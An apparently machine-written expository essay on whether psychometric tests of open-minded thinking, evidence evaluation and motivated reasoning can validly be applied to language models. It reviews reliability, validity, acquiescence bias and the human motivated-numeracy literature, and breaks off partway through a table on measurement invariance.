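# Can Scientific Reasoning Dispositions Be Measured in Language Models?

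## What a reasoning disposition is, and what makes a measurement of it valid

A reasoning disposition is a stable tendency to handle evidence in a certain way, such as looking for facts that might prove one wrong or overlooking them. Psychologists have measured such tendencies in people for decades, using questionnaires and experiments. Researchers now give the same questions and tasks to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These programs learn to predict how a text continues from huge quantities of text, and their developers then train them further to act as assistants. A model's score on a test may not mean the same thing as a person's score.

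A model could strongly agree that people should take evidence against their beliefs into account, yet keep its own answer to a problem after receiving a fact that overturns it. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) documented the second behaviour. It used conversations about invented things with made-up names, so that models could not rely on facts they had learned. General rules supported a conclusion, and new facts then arrived one at a time. After each fact, the model answered whether the conclusion held (yes, no or unknown) and labelled the fact as strengthening the conclusion, weakening it or leaving it unchanged. When GPT-5-mini, an older and small OpenAI model, had been answering yes and a new fact defeated the conclusion, it labelled the fact as weakening the conclusion 95 percent of the time but gave the correct new answer 20 percent of the time.

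The model's treatment of the fact, rather than its agreement with the principle, is probably the observation that measures open-mindedness, but keeping an answer is not in itself a fault. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) describes two opposite failures. A model can keep a wrong answer, or it can drop a right one because someone objected without good reason. A model updates well only if it does neither. The 20 percent counts as failure because a formal procedure fixed the correct answer at every step. The result also depends on the unit of counting. GPT-5-mini looks stubborn when each fact is counted separately but flexible over a whole conversation. In conversations where the correct answer changed between beginning and end, it finished on its mistaken first answer only 2 percent of the time.

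### Disposition and ability

A disposition is what someone tends to do unasked, whereas an ability is what they can do when asked. A reviewer who can find the flaw in any paper, but looks for flaws only in papers she disagrees with, has the ability but lacks the disposition. *Relationship between Thinking Dispositions, Working Memory, and Critical Thinking Ability in Adolescents* makes much the same distinction, between what people are intellectually able to accomplish and how they typically invest their capacities.

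In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested both scientific reasoning ability and open-minded thinking in the same models. On a scientific reasoning test with right and wrong answers, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 all scored a perfect 1.00, against 0.62 for people. On a questionnaire about open-minded thinking, the three scored 0.73, 0.71 and 0.72, against 0.72 for people. The test score is a share of correct answers, while the questionnaire score is an average of ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the same number on each does not mean the same thing. The results therefore don't show that these models can judge evidence far better than the average person but are only averagely inclined to do so.

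In a self-report questionnaire, respondents rate how much they agree with statements about themselves or their standards, whereas in a performance test they are scored on what they do. Stanovich and Toplak (2023) point out in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* that most measurement of open-minded thinking in people relies on questionnaires. Some researchers have looked for alternatives, such as the behavioural measure in *The Ideological Turing Test*.

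A performance test does not necessarily measure disposition, because the score may also depend on ability. The Cognitive Reflection Test, for example, is a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the respondent must work out when it covered half the lake. The tempting answer is 24 days, but the correct answer is 47. Success takes some willingness to distrust the first thought and also some arithmetic, and *Slower is not always better* describes a model of the test in which open-minded thinking and numeric ability both determine the score. A test of disposition also has to leave the respondent free to reason lazily or in a partisan way. If the respondent is told to weigh both sides, the score mostly reflects obedience to instructions. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes this trade-off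 for language models.

This literature concerns three dispositions. The first is open-minded thinking, which Stanovich and Toplak describe as willingness to consider other opinions, sensitivity to evidence against one's current beliefs, willingness to postpone a conclusion, and reflection. The second is evidence evaluation, which means giving each piece of evidence the weight it deserves. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) examines whether a model's stated probabilities move in a sensible direction and by a sensible amount, and whether they depend on the order in which the evidence arrives. The third is resistance to motivated reasoning, which is processing information to reach a desired conclusion instead of an accurate one. Experimenters test for this resistance by holding the evidence fixed and varying which conclusion the respondent would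 like to reach.

### Reliability and validity

Open-mindedness is a construct, an attribute that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from answers and behaviour. Construct validity is the degree to which test scores can be interpreted as measurements of the intended construct. Reliability is only the consistency of the scores.

A bathroom scale can be perfectly reliable and still be wrong. If it adds five kilos to everybody, it shows 75 every day for a person who weighs 70, and repeating the measurement a hundred times will not reveal the error. Lin gives an example closer to the situation of language models. A clinical thermometer works well in people, but in boiling water it steadily shows its maximum reading, which gives almost no information about the water's temperature.

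Reliability comes in several forms, and a measurement can have one without another. Test–retest reliability is agreement between two occasions, parallel-forms reliability is agreement between two wordings of the same test, and internal consistency is agreement among the items. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. When they reworded the items, most models were about as consistent as a group of 150 people. But when they reversed the order of the answer options, some models became much less consistent. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, kept the same answer on only 19 percent of the sexism items.

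The same thing happened in the experiment with invented objects. Accuracy scores hardly varied across 20 freshly generated sets of problems, so they were highly reliable in one sense. Sadhu and colleagues then swapped the order of the two questions for six models, so that each model labelled the new fact before answering whether the conclusion held. Google's Gemma-4-31B went from recognising weakening facts 97 percent of the time to 26 percent. Another Gemma model had been equally accurate on welcome and unwelcome facts, but after the swap it was 26 percentage points more accurate on the welcome ones. GPT-5-mini was not among the six, so its 95 percent may also depend partly on the order of the questions.

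Poor reliability also limits the correlations that later studies can find. A test's observed correlation with some outcome cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability, so a test with a reliability of 0.40 can show a correlation of at most about 0.63, even if the true relationship is perfect. A reliable test can still be invalid. Lin cites a strict view that a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in whatever is being measured and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. On the more usual view, validity is a property of an interpretation of scores, and evidence has to support that interpretation. Evidence gathered from people does not automatically support the same interpretation of a machine's scores.

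### Correlation, alpha and factors

Much of that evidence is statistical. A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two quantities move together. It is near +1 if respondents who score high on one item also score high on another, near −1 if they score low on the other, and about 0 if scores on one item don't help predict scores on the other.

Cronbach's alpha, the standard figure for internal consistency, grows out of the correlations among all the items of a test. In its simplest form, with *k* items and an average correlation *r* between them,

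alpha = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

*Cognitive styles and psi* reports an alpha of 0.73 for a ten-item questionnaire on open-minded thinking in people, which the authors consider adequate. By this formula, it corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.21 between items. Twenty items with the same average correlation would reach 0.84. Alpha therefore increases with the number of items, and it measures whether items vary together without showing why they do.

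The reason for an answer matters a great deal with language models. A well-made questionnaire mixes forward-keyed items, where agreement signals the trait, with reverse-keyed items such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness", where agreement signals its absence. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) uses this mix to separate the trait from a bias toward agreeing with any item. On a scale from 1 to 5, a respondent who averages 4 on forward items and 2 on reverse items is responding to content, while one who averages 4 on both is agreeing regardless of content. Half the difference between the averages (forward minus reverse) estimates the trait, as a distance from the midpoint of 3. Half their sum, minus 3, estimates the bias. The first respondent therefore has a trait score of +1 and a bias of 0,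 and the second has a trait score of 0 and a bias of +1.

They applied this to a 300-item personality inventory answered by 56 models and about 21,000 people. This kind of bias accounted for 9 to 16 percent of the differences between people and 81 to 90 percent of the differences between models. If all the items in a questionnaire are scored in the same direction, the bias pushes every answer the same way, and alpha is high even without an underlying trait.

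Factor analysis starts from the same table of correlations and looks for a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, that could have produced it. If ten items all correlate because open-minded people endorse them, one factor is enough to explain the correlations. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the items that captures as much of their variation as possible, which summarizes the responses without assuming what caused them. With either method, the researcher chooses the label "open-mindedness" after reading the items. That label may be wrong, because a general habit of agreeing can also produce a strong first factor.

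### Five sources of evidence for validity

Psychologists usually sort the evidence for an interpretation into five types, and Lin applies all five to language models. The first is content, meaning whether the items cover the construct. For example, an open-mindedness questionnaire with questions only about politics would miss how the respondent treats an awkward laboratory result.

Evidence about response processes concerns how an answer was produced. Lin describes a test of recognising social blunders on which an older Meta model, LLaMA2-70B, outscored people and GPT-4. The model had a fixed tendency to judge that characters did not know something, which happened to be correct on this test. When the researchers added stories in which the character did know, the model failed to adjust. Open-mindedness tests have the same weakness, since a model that accepts every objection will get full marks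 if all the objections are sound. A model's treatment of contrary facts is therefore better evidence of open-mindedness than its agreement with a principle, but only if the test also includes bad objections, which the model should resist.

Alpha and factor analysis test internal structure, which is whether the items group as the theory predicts. In personality research on language models, the items mostly have not. Factor models that describe human answers fit the models' answers poorly, and Lin interprets this as a sign that something other than the human traits organises the responses.

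For predicting behaviour, the most important evidence of validity is how scores relate to other variables. In the questionnaires used by Jung and colleagues, models that scored higher on sexism also scored higher on racism, with a correlation of 0.47, as theory and studies of people predict. But both scores correlated negatively with biased behaviour, measured by the language of reference letters the models wrote for men and women and the neighbourhoods they recommended to Black and white house-hunters. Models that behaved with more bias tended to score lower on the questionnaires. Questionnaire scores can evidently correlate with one another as expected without measuring what they are supposed to measure. Building the items around the habits of chatbots did not solve this problem in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026),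 which reported alphas of at least 0.93 but an average correlation of 0.09 with human ratings of behaviour.

The last heading, consequences, covers what happens when people act on the interpretation. A firm that deploys a model because it scored low on a sexism questionnaire may spread bias that the questionnaire missed. A laboratory that chose a model to review evidence because it endorsed open-minded statements would run a similar risk.

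### How a model comes to answer an item

A person answers a questionnaire item by drawing on memories, opinions and perhaps the wish to look good, whereas a model continues the text of a prompt. Zhou and colleagues begin their prompt with "Please act like a participant in this survey", then explain the rating scale and list the statements. That instruction makes it unclear whether the score describes the model or its imitation of a typical survey participant. Average scores on open-minded thinking are what one would expect from such an imitation.

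The model then computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Suppose it gives "5" a probability of 70 percent and "4" 30 percent. A setting called temperature governs how the program chooses between them. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, so the answer is always 5. At temperature 1 it draws according to the probabilities, so about 30 runs in a hundred return a 4. Temperature 0 gives nearly perfect test–retest reliability, but Lin notes that it may be the setting that least resembles how people ordinarily use the model.

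Wording affects the probabilities, even when it carries no meaning. Lin reports that, in an experiment on moral dilemmas, replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. Earlier answers also affect the probabilities. If a researcher presents all the items in one conversation, the model's earlier replies become part of its input, and later replies tend to be consistent with them because of the shared conversation. Meyer and colleagues avoided this problem by presenting each item separately, as did Jung and colleagues.

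Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, also affects how a model answers. Developers commonly reward answers that human raters prefer, and raters tend to like agreement and good sentiments. A model may therefore endorse an admirable statement about evidence because training rewarded such endorsements, regardless of how it handles evidence later. Some models even agree both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts.

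Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning trace can greatly change the result. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B runs with or without one. In experiments by Sadhu and colleagues, it answered correctly after an unwelcome fact 31 percent of the time without the trace and 87 percent of the time with it, and its bias on that type of problem nearly disappeared. GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering but still did badly, so a trace does not guarantee good performance. If turning on a mode removes the tendency, it is hard to say which score belongs to "the model", so it is safest to report each score with both the model and its settings.

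### Why a hundred answers are not a hundred respondents

A survey of a hundred people shows how an attitude varies in a population, because the people differ in upbringing, knowledge and temperament. A hundred answers from one model to the same question are easy to collect and look the same in a spreadsheet, but they all come from one network with the same training. In the example above, they would show that the probability of a 5 is about 70 percent, give or take nine points. Ten thousand runs would narrow the margin to about one point but would still reveal nothing about any other model. A researcher who enters those runs into a standard test as ten thousand participants will get a very small margin of error for something the data do not measure.

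Alpha and factor analysis are affected more, because both depend on differences between respondents. Runs of a single model differ only through random sampling, and at temperature 0 they normally don't differ at all, so the correlations can't be computed. Jung and colleagues left out both statistics for this reason. They treated each model as one individual and compared 17 of them, as Meyer and colleagues did with 56. Other researchers have created a sample within one model by assigning it different personas, but the results may then depend on the personas chosen. Comparing separate models is the cleaner design, though nobody has settled what makes a collection of models a proper sample. Several of Jung and colleagues' 17 models are different sizes from the same Gemma, Llama or Qwen family, and it is unclear how far these models count as separate individuals.

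## How well the instruments work in people

Each human respondent is a separate individual, so the usual statistics apply. Psychologists have used questionnaires to measure open-minded thinking for more than 25 years. The scores predict how well people solve many kinds of reasoning problems, but not how fairly they treat evidence on the issues they care about most.

### The questionnaires and tests

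The psychologist Jonathan Baron introduced actively open-minded thinking (AOT) in the 1980s as a standard of good thinking. In *Psychometric properties of the Actively Open-minded Thinking scale*, Janssen, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2020) summarise AOT as searching for possibilities and evidence as thoroughly as the question deserves, matching confidence to the amount and quality of the thinking, and being fair to possibilities other than the one first favoured. "Actively" means looking for contrary evidence instead of waiting for it to turn up.

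Keith Stanovich and Richard West turned this standard into a questionnaire in 1997, and their 41-item version of 2007 became the most widely used. Other researchers shortened it in various ways. Janssen and colleagues found 36 studies that had used it, 12 of them with a different selection of items, and none of the 36 had tested whether the items measured one trait. In 2023 Stanovich and Toplak recommended a 13-item version. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (disagree strongly) to 6 (agree strongly), with no neutral option. The researcher reverses the ratings on eight items, so that a 6 counts as a 1, and then adds up all 13. Someone who strongly agreed with every statement would score 38, below the midpoint of 45.5, so a habit of agreeing does not produce a high score on this version.

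Baron's own, shorter questionnaire currently has 11 items. According to UBC Sauder's *Actively Open-Minded Thinking Beliefs (AOT)*, a business school's guide to the scale, it assesses whether people believe that actively open-minded thinking is good, and "is not a measure of thinking itself". Baron originally meant it to show a relation between people's standards for good thinking and their actual thinking. That relation is a finding about people, and a high score alone does not show that it holds for a particular respondent.

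Gordon Pennycook and colleagues built a narrower scale, the AOT-E, in 2020 from eight of the 41 items, all about whether beliefs should change in response to evidence. Bonafé-Pontes, Bastos and Pilati (2025), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking About Evidence (AOT-E) Scale*, report that AOT-E scores correlated at 0.35 with scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test. The two instruments therefore overlap, but a person's score on one poorly predicts their score on the other.

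The Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005, originally had three puzzles, including the one about lily pads. The Scientific Reasoning Scale, by Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff (2017), presents 11 short research scenarios on ideas such as control groups, confounding and random assignment, each with a statement to judge true or false. Guessing would give an average of 5.5 correct answers. The Scientific Reasoning Scale is the closest of all these instruments to a pure test of ability, because the respondent can see from each statement which inference to check.

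| Instrument | Scoring | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| AOT, 13 items (2023) | Sum of ratings from 1 to 6; range 13 to 78 | "Coming to decisions quickly is a sign of wisdom" (reversed) |
| Baron's AOT, 11 items | Ratings on a five-point scale | "People should search actively for reasons why they might be wrong" |
| AOT-E, 8 items | Sum of ratings from 1 to 6; range 8 to 48 | "No one can talk me out of something I know is right" (reversed) |
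| Cognitive Reflection Test, 3 items | Number correct | A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? (5 cents; the tempting answer is 10) |
| Scientific Reasoning Scale, 11 items | Number correct | States with larger parks have fewer endangered species. True or false: this shows that enlarging parks would reduce the number of endangered species. (False) |

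### What the questionnaires predict

Stanovich, West and Toplak also built a battery of 20 reasoning subtests on matters such as probability and overconfidence. Scores on their 30-item AOT questionnaire correlated with scores on all 20. For 17 of them, the questionnaire improved the prediction even after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability, so it does not just measure intelligence.

Many of these tasks contain a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, people read about Linda, who cares about social justice, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. Many choose the feminist bank teller because the description fits, but that can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Stanovich and Toplak think the questionnaire predicts success on these tasks because it picks up a willingness to set aside the first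 response that comes to mind and work through an alternative, which they call cognitive decoupling.

High scorers also tend to hold fewer superstitious beliefs. In data from 2016, the correlation was −0.44 among university students and −0.59 among online workers. The same project found correlations between −0.26 and −0.48 for belief in conspiracy theories, but another team using the older 41-item version found only −0.07.

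Some of the strongest correlations were partly due to a single word. Several teams using short versions of the questionnaire reported correlations between −0.58 and −0.70 with measures of religiosity, whereas Stanovich's group had consistently found −0.25 to −0.40. Short questionnaires are not very reliable, and unreliability weakens correlations, so the true relationship would have to be even stronger than reported. If a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.65 shows a correlation of −0.70, the corrected figure is −0.70 divided by the square root of 0.65, or about −0.87, and correcting for error in the religiosity measure brings it closer to −1. If these results were accurate, being religious and being closed-minded would be nearly the same thing.

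Stanovich and Toplak traced the discrepancy to items about revising one's "beliefs", which made up half or more of these short versions. A religious respondent may take the word to mean her faith, while a secular one may think of something easier to give up, such as a preference for a particular supermarket's deli. When Pennycook and colleagues replaced "belief" with "opinion", the correlation with religious belief fell from −0.42 to −0.20. The original wording violated measurement invariance, which requires a test to relate to its construct in the same way in two populations. Stanovich and Toplak admit they missed the problem for years, perhaps because everyone writing the items was secular.

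### Do the items measure one trait?

A total score is only meaningful if the items have something in common. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman (2018), in *Actively open-minded thinking*, analysed the 41-item version and found four dimensions, which they labelled dogmatism, fact resistance, liberalism and belief personification. Some concern attitudes to knowledge and others attitudes to people. No single factor accounted for all four.

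Janssen and colleagues tested whether the questionnaire could rank people at all, using Mokken scale analysis, which makes fewer assumptions about the data than factor analysis. An item helps to rank people if those with more of the trait are steadily more likely to agree with it. The coefficient *H* is the strength of the association between items divided by the maximum that the distribution of answers allows. It is 1 if the items put everyone in a consistent order and 0 if they are unrelated, and the usual minimum for a usable scale is 0.3.

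In two samples of Dutch first-year students, with 930 and 509 people, *H* was 0.105 and 0.100. No item reached 0.2. A search for smaller sets that might work found only clusters of two to five items and left more than half of the 41 unused. Yet Cronbach's alpha was about 0.8 in both samples, which most researchers would consider good. With 41 items, an alpha of 0.81 requires an average correlation between items of only 0.09.

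In both samples, each cluster also consists entirely of forward-keyed items or entirely of reverse-keyed items. If the items grouped by content alone, we would expect at least a few mixed clusters, so a tendency to agree or disagree regardless of content may have shaped these answers too.

Stanovich and Toplak do not discuss the Dutch analysis, but they reply to the finding of four dimensions. They point out that three of the four consisted of items they have since dropped, many of them borrowed from scales of dogmatism or of openness to other values. The remaining dimension, fact resistance, consisted mainly of items about revising beliefs and correlated most with superstition and trust in alternative medicine. They estimate an alpha of 0.84 for the 13-item version, based on the 12 items that they had data for in the same sample. That corresponds to an average correlation between items of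 about 0.30, so the new version is far more coherent than the one the Dutch students completed. AOT-E is about equally coherent, and Bonafé-Pontes and colleagues found a single factor in both American and Brazilian answers to it, though a direct comparison of the two countries also found differences.

This reasonably answers the charge that the old questionnaire mixed several things together. It does not show that the new questionnaire can rank people, because nobody involved in the exchange repeated the Dutch test on the new items. Janssen and colleagues used a translation and a narrow population, and they called for the test to be repeated with English data.

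### Open-minded people with one-sided arguments

Scores on questionnaires for actively open-minded thinking do not predict who avoids myside bias, which is evaluating or producing evidence in a way that favours one's own prior opinion. Yet actively open-minded thinking should prevent this bias almost by definition, and Baron and his colleagues describe the concept as a set of dispositions aimed at avoiding it.

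In 2003, Toplak and Stanovich asked people to list arguments on several public issues. People gave more arguments for their own side than against it, and those with high AOT scores did so just as much as the rest. In 2007, Macpherson and Stanovich measured this bias in the arguments people produced and in how they evaluated evidence. Neither measure had a statistically significant correlation with AOT or with enjoyment of thinking. Kahan and Corbin found that American liberals and conservatives with high AOT scores disagreed more about climate change than those with low scores, the reverse of what one would expect. A later study did not reproduce that reversal, but it found no protective effect of AOT either.

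Stanovich and Toplak call this conclusion "disconcerting". They begin their explanation by distinguishing myside bias from belief bias, in which ordinary knowledge interferes with logic. For example, many people accept the argument that all living things need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are living things. The argument is invalid, but they accept it because the conclusion is true. AOT scores do predict resistance to this error. But myside bias involves convictions, which, unlike beliefs about roses, carry emotional commitment and often express a person's values. Evidence can settle whether health care is the second-largest item in the US federal budget, but not whether Americans spend too much on it. The detachment people need to solve a logic puzzle may be too weak to overcome bias when they reason about their convictions.

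Baron's explanation is that the questionnaire records which standards people endorse, and people may meet those standards in most areas but not where they feel strongly committed. On both accounts, the questionnaires are least informative on contested questions, where a measure of open-mindedness would be most useful.

Stronger evidence against a general disposition is that people who show a lot of myside bias on one issue do not tend to show a lot of it on another, while some beliefs reliably produce more bias than others. If these findings hold, the bias depends more on the belief than on the person, and no questionnaire about people's general tendencies could predict it well. Stanovich and Toplak conclude that researchers have to present people with evidence against a specific belief and observe how they respond.

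### The motivated numeracy task

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) took a similar approach in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, which reports one of the field's most influential experiments. They gave people a small table of results from an invented study and asked what it showed. In the neutral version, the study tested a new skin cream. Iowa State University's class handout *Survey Question* reproduces the numbers.

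| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Total | Share that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 298 | 74.8% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 128 | 83.6% |

Participants saw only the four counts, not the calculations in the last two columns. They had to conclude either that people who used the cream were more likely to get better than those who didn't, or that they were more likely to get worse.

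The cream appears to have done harm. Of the 298 patients who used it, 223 (75%) got better, compared with 107 of the 128 (84%) who didn't use it. If users had recovered at the same rate as non-users, about 249 of them would have improved. Most people's first impression is that the cream works, because 223 users got better and only 75 got worse. That comparison leaves out the non-users, who mostly recovered too. Another common mistake is to compare the 223 users who improved with the 107 non-users who did, without accounting for the fact that more than twice as many people used the cream.

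The problem had four versions, all with the same numbers. Swapping the labels "better" and "worse" produced a second skin-cream problem with the opposite correct answer. The other two versions showed whether crime had increased or decreased in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives the counts for one of them: crime increased in 223 cities with gun control and decreased in 75, and it increased in 107 cities without gun control and decreased in 21. Someone using the shortcuts would conclude that gun control increases crime, but crime increased in a smaller share of the cities with gun control (75%) than of those without it (84%).

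The 1,111 participants were American adults, and each saw one version. Kahan and colleagues also measured their political outlook and their numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. They wanted to decide between two explanations of public disputes about science. If people disagree because they find evidence hard to understand, more numerate people should disagree less. If people use their reasoning to defend their group's views, more numerate people should do this better and might disagree more.

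Overall, 59 percent answered wrongly, more than the 50 percent expected from guessing, which shows that the shortcuts misled people. On the skin-cream problem, more numerate people did better and politics made no difference. On the gun problem, people did better when the correct answer suited their politics. This advantage was 25 percentage points among people with three correct answers on the numeracy test and 45 points among those with seven.

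Kahan and colleagues explain the wider gap by selective effort. Suppose a numerate liberal sees the table in which the shortcut suggests that gun control increases crime. She dislikes that conclusion, so she examines the numbers more carefully and finds the correct answer. A numerate conservative likes the first impression and stops there. A less numerate liberal may also dislike the first impression but can't find the error. The data fit this explanation fairly well. Numeracy helped a great deal when the correct answer was welcome and little when it was not. However, the gap widened by an estimated 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so the data were compatible with anything from a very small effect (4 points) to a very large one (36 points).

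### Are numerate people really more biased?

Later studies have mostly confirmed the political gap but not its growth with numeracy. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found the gap but not the growth. When they made participants consider competing interpretations of the data before answering, the more numerate were more likely to choose a correct interpretation that contradicted their beliefs. *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project website, questioned whether Ballarini and Sloman's study was a convincing replication. Kahan and Peters also reported their own large online replication, with results similar to the original.

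Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, gave 1,202 people six problems each, on topics including climate change and health insurance. They also did better when the correct answer suited their politics, and this was equally true of the more and less numerate participants. But the study was a weak test of selective effort. Through an oversight, one of the usual shortcuts always led to the correct answer, so participants often had no misleading first impression to overcome. The political gap appeared even on easy problems, such as comparing 20 recoveries out of 30 with 15 out of 30, which suggests that some people relied little on the table.

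Two later replications are harder to dismiss. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) fixed their methods in advance, used a large sample and did not reproduce the numeracy effect in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tested a nationally representative sample on five contentious issues in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. People were more accurate when the result agreed with their politics, but numeracy improved accuracy whether or not the result agreed.

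Some evidence still supports Kahan. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, cite one 2022 study as an exception to the failed replications. PsyPost's *Study finds coronavirus-related polarization is stronger among people higher in cognitive ability* describes a survey of 1,267 Americans in early 2020 that also supports his view. But the survey measured opinions about the pandemic rather than how people read a fixed piece of evidence, and people with higher cognitive ability may follow political news more closely. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* tested 1,114 people with tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and Democrats and Republicans did about equally well.

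On balance, the claim that numeracy makes people more biased has not held up, while the political gap itself is fairly robust on some issues. The gap also depends on how much arithmetic is needed to interpret the table. Gustafsson and colleagues used a question about Muslim prayer rooms and support for extremism, then showed participants the same table again with help. Explaining how to calculate the answer reduced the bias only slightly, but printing the percentages next to the counts reduced it substantially. So at least part of the bias comes from people relying on what they already believe when the arithmetic is tedious.

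### Prior beliefs or motivation?

The political gap does not by itself show that anybody was reasoning towards a desired conclusion. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* examines Kahan's definition of motivated reasoning as unconsciously fitting one's assessment of information to some goal other than finding the truth. In political cases, that goal is to protect one's identity as a member of a group. But liberals and conservatives start with different beliefs about guns, as well as wanting different things to be true, and different beliefs can lead people to different judgments even if they care only about accuracy.

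In a 2019 review of research on climate change, James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued that much of the evidence for motivated reasoning fits equally well with people who are trying to be accurate but disagree about which sources are credible. For example, suppose a study reports that a policy reduces crime. Anna was 90 percent sure of this beforehand, while Ben thought it only 10 percent likely. Both know that half of such studies are sound and reach the right answer 90 percent of the time, and that the other half are no more accurate than a coin toss.

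Anna would expect a sound study to report a reduction with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and a worthless one to report it with probability 0.5. After seeing the report, she should believe that the study is sound with probability 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.5), or about 62 percent. Ben would expect a sound study to report a reduction with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so he should believe that it is sound with probability 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.5), or about 26 percent. They disagree sharply about the quality of the same study, although neither has a stake in the answer.

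Both also move towards the study's conclusion. Anna's confidence that the policy works rises from 90 to about 95 percent, and Ben's from 10 to about 21 percent. If an experimenter asked them only to rate the study, their answers would look biased. Recording their beliefs before and after would show that both responded sensibly to the evidence.

Kahan's task seems to avoid the problem, because the table has one correct reading whatever the reader believes about guns. But Baker and colleagues note that participants may confuse what the table shows with what is true overall, and answer the second question. Their mistake would then come from misunderstanding the instructions, not from a motive. Prior beliefs can also affect how hard people check. An accountant who wants accurate books rechecks a total that seems wrong and accepts one that seems right. A liberal who expects gun control to work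 has the same reason to recheck a table that appears to show the opposite. Selective effort therefore does not prove a political motive.

The original data contain a hint of such expectations. Participants with average politics and average numeracy were 26 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data showed that the gun ban increased crime. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this and suggest that many participants, whatever their politics, expected the ban to fail.

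Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, tried to separate the two explanations by measuring people's prior beliefs about each issue and adjusting for them statistically. Political identity still affected how people judged evidence, but there was no sign that the effect was larger in more sophisticated thinkers. Prior beliefs, however, did fairly consistently have a stronger influence on more sophisticated thinkers. The political gap also remained when Stagnaro and colleagues made a similar adjustment.

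These results favour the view that loyalty has some effect of its own, but they don't settle it. A survey question measures a person's prior beliefs only roughly, and whatever it misses will look like an effect of politics. Assigning the motive at random is a cleaner method. In 1995, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues did this by assigning students to be the plaintiff or the defendant in a simulated lawsuit and asking them to predict the judge's award. Plaintiffs predicted higher awards than defendants, and the difference was larger when the students learned their role before reading the case rather than after. The students had no earlier opinions about the case, and their roles were random, so different prior beliefs cannot explain the result.

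## Arguments for and against giving human tests to models

The students in the lawsuit experiment had a reason to prefer one outcome because the experimenters had given them a side. Psychologists assume that people have beliefs and preferences, and argue only about how well a test measures them. Researchers who test a language model first have to ask whether it has beliefs or preferences to measure.

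### Does the attribute exist?

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) sets out a strict view, on which a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and causes the scores. A correlation with another measure is not enough. Taller people tend to be heavier, for example, but a tape measure does not measure weight. On this view, researchers should validate a test by studying how the attribute affects the answers.

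Lin applies this to language models. A model may endorse the statement "I worry about the future", but human anxiety presupposes an experience of time, a lasting self and a body that threats can harm. Nobody has established that current models have these. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) compare giving human tests to models to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where nobody would conclude from a reading of 0 that the robot is dead. They also note that establishing an attribute can take decades even in people. Psychologists proposed in 1974 that people have a working memory, and it took a long series of experiments to indicate that it was distinct from short-term memory.

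Open-mindedness has less to do with bodies and feelings than anxiety does, so the existence condition is less of an obstacle. The causal condition is harder to meet, since training may have rewarded a model for endorsing open-minded statements regardless of how it treats evidence.

Researchers can test what a questionnaire measures more directly in models than in people, because they can alter a model's parameters, training data or context, as Sühr and colleagues note. For example, they could train one copy of a model to weigh contrary evidence correctly in thousands of problems, and another only to endorse open-minded statements. If the questionnaire score rose only in the second copy, the questionnaire would not be measuring how models weigh evidence.

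The causal condition is also easier to meet than it may seem. Borsboom (2015) argues in *What is causal about individual differences?* that differences in a trait between people can cause differences in their scores, even if the trait is not a cause inside any one person. By the same logic, researchers don't have to find an open-mindedness component inside a neural network, but they do need a population of models that differ in open-mindedness. Running one model a thousand times does not provide such a population.

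### Equal scores with different meanings

Even if people and models both have the attribute, comparing their scores requires measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues use a definition from 1993. Let *X* be the answers, *ξ* the true level of the trait and *g* the group a respondent belongs to. Then for every level *y* of the trait,

F(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = F(*X* | *ξ* = *y*),

where F is the distribution of answers. In words, once we know how open-minded respondents are, knowing whether they are people or models should tell us nothing more about how they will answer.

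Suppose a group of people has a true average of 4 on a five-point scale and no bias towards agreeing, while a group of models has a true average of 3 and a bias that adds one point to every answer.

| | True trait | Bias | Average answer, forward-keyed items | Average answer, reverse-keyed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
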